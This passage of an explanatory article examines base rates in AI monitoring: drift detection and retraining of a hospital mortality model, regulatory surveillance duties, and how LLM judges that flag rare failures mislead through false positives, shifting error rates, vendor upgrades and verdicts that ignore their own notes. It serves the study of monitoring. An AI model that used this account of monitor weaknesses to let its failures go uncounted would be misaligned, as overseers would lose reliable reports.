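The detector also reacted to patients under 65 and to those admitted from nursing homes or other hospitals, but not to a patient's sex.

Label shift can't lower the AUC, so updating only the base rate would have been the wrong remedy at the hospital with the laboratory changes, where doctors were ordering tests at a different rate. When the community model was used at academic hospitals, its AUC for younger patients rose by 0.07, but the area under its precision-recall curve, which plots PPV against sensitivity, fell by 0.26. That area depends on prevalence, so a lower death rate could explain the fall even though the model ranked these patients better.

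Subasri and colleagues then simulated daily monitoring from March 2019 to August 2020, retraining the model when a test on the last 14 days of data found a shift at the 1% level. They report that this worked better than updating on a fixed schedule or not at all. They also report an AUC gain of 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic, which is hard to believe. It would require the unchanged model's AUC to be 0.56 or lower, but the AUCs they report for individual groups of diagnoses range from 0.75 to 0.87. The study is therefore better evidence that updating can help than of how much it helps. The paper is also inconsistent about which of the two laboratory changes came first, which makes it hard to judge how quickly the detector reacted.

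False alarms matter here because each one can trigger retraining, which can make the model worse at some hospitals. When the team fine-tuned the model on more and more data from community hospitals, its performance at academic hospitals steadily declined. The period contains 39 separate 14-day windows, and 39 independent tests at the 1% level have a 32% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

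### What regulators require

According to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance emphasises continued evaluation of medical software, including statistically valid monitoring of its performance in real use. But the paper cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

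The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its lifetime. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places a similar duty on providers of high-risk AI systems. The articles that create these duties do not mention disease prevalence, so a hospital can't assume that a manufacturer is checking the base rate among the hospital's patients.

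It may also be unclear who should do the checking. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, lists changes in prevalence among the reasons that predictions fail. Its participants commonly reported models that stopped working on new groups. Subasri and colleagues write that regulation does not clearly define which parts of a continually updated system may change after authorisation. That uncertainty could apply even to a new base rate, which changes every output but leaves the model as it was.

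### Automated judges that count rare failures

AI developers have a similar problem when they estimate how often their systems fail. Many use a language model as a judge, which reads another model's outputs and flags those that seem to break a rule. If failures are rare, most flags can be false. The two-class formula for prevalence gives these results for a judge with 80% sensitivity that flags 1.2% of outputs:

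| Judge's false-positive rate | Implied failure rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.51% | 34% |
| 1.0% | 0.25% | 17% |
| 1.2% | 0% | 0% |

A difference of 0.2 percentage points in the false-positive rate therefore determines whether there is any evidence of failures. To measure a rate near 1% to within ±0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence, people would have to check about 38,000 outputs that did not fail.

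OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures significantly and compares the task to testing for a rare disease. The post gives no error rates for the detector. If the true rate were 0.07%, a detector with 80% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag 0.16% of users, and nearly two thirds of those flags would be false.

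Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the two-class formula to judges and add a confidence interval. In terms of failures, the variance of the corrected rate π is approximately

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − π)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here f is the share of the n outputs that the judge flags, Se and Sp are its sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of non-failures and failures that people have checked. If the judge with a 1% false-positive rate has evaluated 100,000 outputs, and people have checked 2,000 non-failures and 100 failures, the estimate is 0.25% with a standard error of 0.28 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no failures. About 97% of the variance comes from the 2,000 non-failures, so running the judge on more outputs would hardly help. Lee and colleagues propose a small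 pilot to decide which kind of label to collect, which in this case would be labels for non-failures. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the large-sample distribution of the same estimator.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the formula to convert a limit on failures into a limit on flagged outputs, for developers who only need to know whether failures stay below that limit. If the failure limit is 0.5%, the same judge may flag at most 1% + 0.79 × 0.5%, or about 1.4%, of outputs, before allowing for sampling error.

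### When the judge's error rates change

If the failure rate changes, the correction remains valid only if the judge's error rates stay the same, which is the label shift assumption again. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) acknowledges this when it uses GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs as similar or not. It estimated the judge's error rates from 164 labelled pairs. The false-positive rate of 3.2% is based on three errors in 94 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%.

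*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's error rates can also depend on which model it is assessing. Judges marked two models' answers to exam questions, and Fiedler measured each judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the formula. For biology, this value was 0.09 for one judge on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Applying the judge's error rates on one model to both made the more accurate model look worse, with an interval that excluded the true value. In simulations where the judge was weak and its error rates differed greatly between models, correcting both models' results with the same error rates was less accurate than using the raw counts. A developer who compares failure rates before and after an update should therefore measure the judge's errors separately on each version.

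The judge can change too. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of an education product used by millions of teachers. When a vendor upgraded the model behind one judge, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product had not got worse. A second model later re-examined 140,000 flags and did not corroborate 94% of them.

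Some false flags come from the judge model's own standard of acceptable behaviour. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) used a language model to extract failures from programmers' sessions with coding agents. The model flagged behaviour as inappropriate even when the programmer had expressed no dissatisfaction. A second pass kept 53.9% of the 29,896 records.

### Reducing false flags and finding missed failures

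Rohlfs and colleagues reduced false flags by running some judges up to five times and counting a failure only if every run agreed. They also chose a model for each judge and rewrote many of the instructions so that the judges would ignore borderline cases. On their benchmark, the share of flags that were real rose from 24 of 4,002 to 43 of 88. The judges still flagged all 570 severe failures that the team had written as a check, but these were deliberately obvious, so the result doesn't measure the judges' sensitivity to ordinary failures.

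Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe Pinterest's system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. When the measured rate rises suddenly, they label the same items again and send the most influential ones to experts before accepting the rise as real. They apply the two-class formula once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. The system samples risky content more often, then weights each sampled item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so the oversampling doesn't bias the estimate. A hospital could use the same sampling method to look for missed cases among unflagged patients.

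No formula can recover the failure rate from a judge that never flags anything. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an automated check on a system that takes food orders. The check passed all 100 conversations in a batch in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The underlying judge often recorded problems in its notes, but the final verdict depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules. With zero flags, the two-class formula gives a failure rate of zero or less. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that an evaluation may never discover a kind of failure that has no chance of being checked against the truth.

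Developers can also deliberately make failures more common and then reweight the results to estimate the original rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) finds that reweighted estimates can be far too low, or occasionally far too high, when the amplified failures include few of those the original model produces.

### Showing the evidence and the base rate separately

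Developers could also show users the case evidence and the base rate as separate numbers. Forensic scientists often keep the two apart. A DNA expert reports how much more probable the match is if the suspect left the trace than if someone else did, and the court decides how probable the suspect's involvement was before considering the DNA evidence.

A diagnostic model could display three numbers: a likelihood ratio of 8, a local base rate of 2% and the resulting probability of 14%. A doctor who knows the base rate is out of date could replace it, and one who knows the patient comes from a high-risk ward could see whether the model had already accounted for that. The hospital could also monitor each number separately.

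Showing the likelihood ratio alone would be risky, because people may mistake a ratio of 8 for odds of 8 to 1. The judge with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate has a likelihood ratio of 80, but when 0.25% of outputs fail, only 17% of the outputs it flags are failures. Many doctors would also struggle to combine the ratio with the base rate themselves, as clinicians did in the study by Rodman and colleagues. The display should therefore do the multiplication and update the result when the user changes the base rate.

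Developers can calculate the likelihood ratio from a model's output only if the model is calibrated and they know its training base rate. Most general-purpose language models don't meet these conditions. Even when a model does, a doctor who adjusts its output for a ward's base rate will count the ward's effect on risk twice if the model has already learned to recognise the ward.
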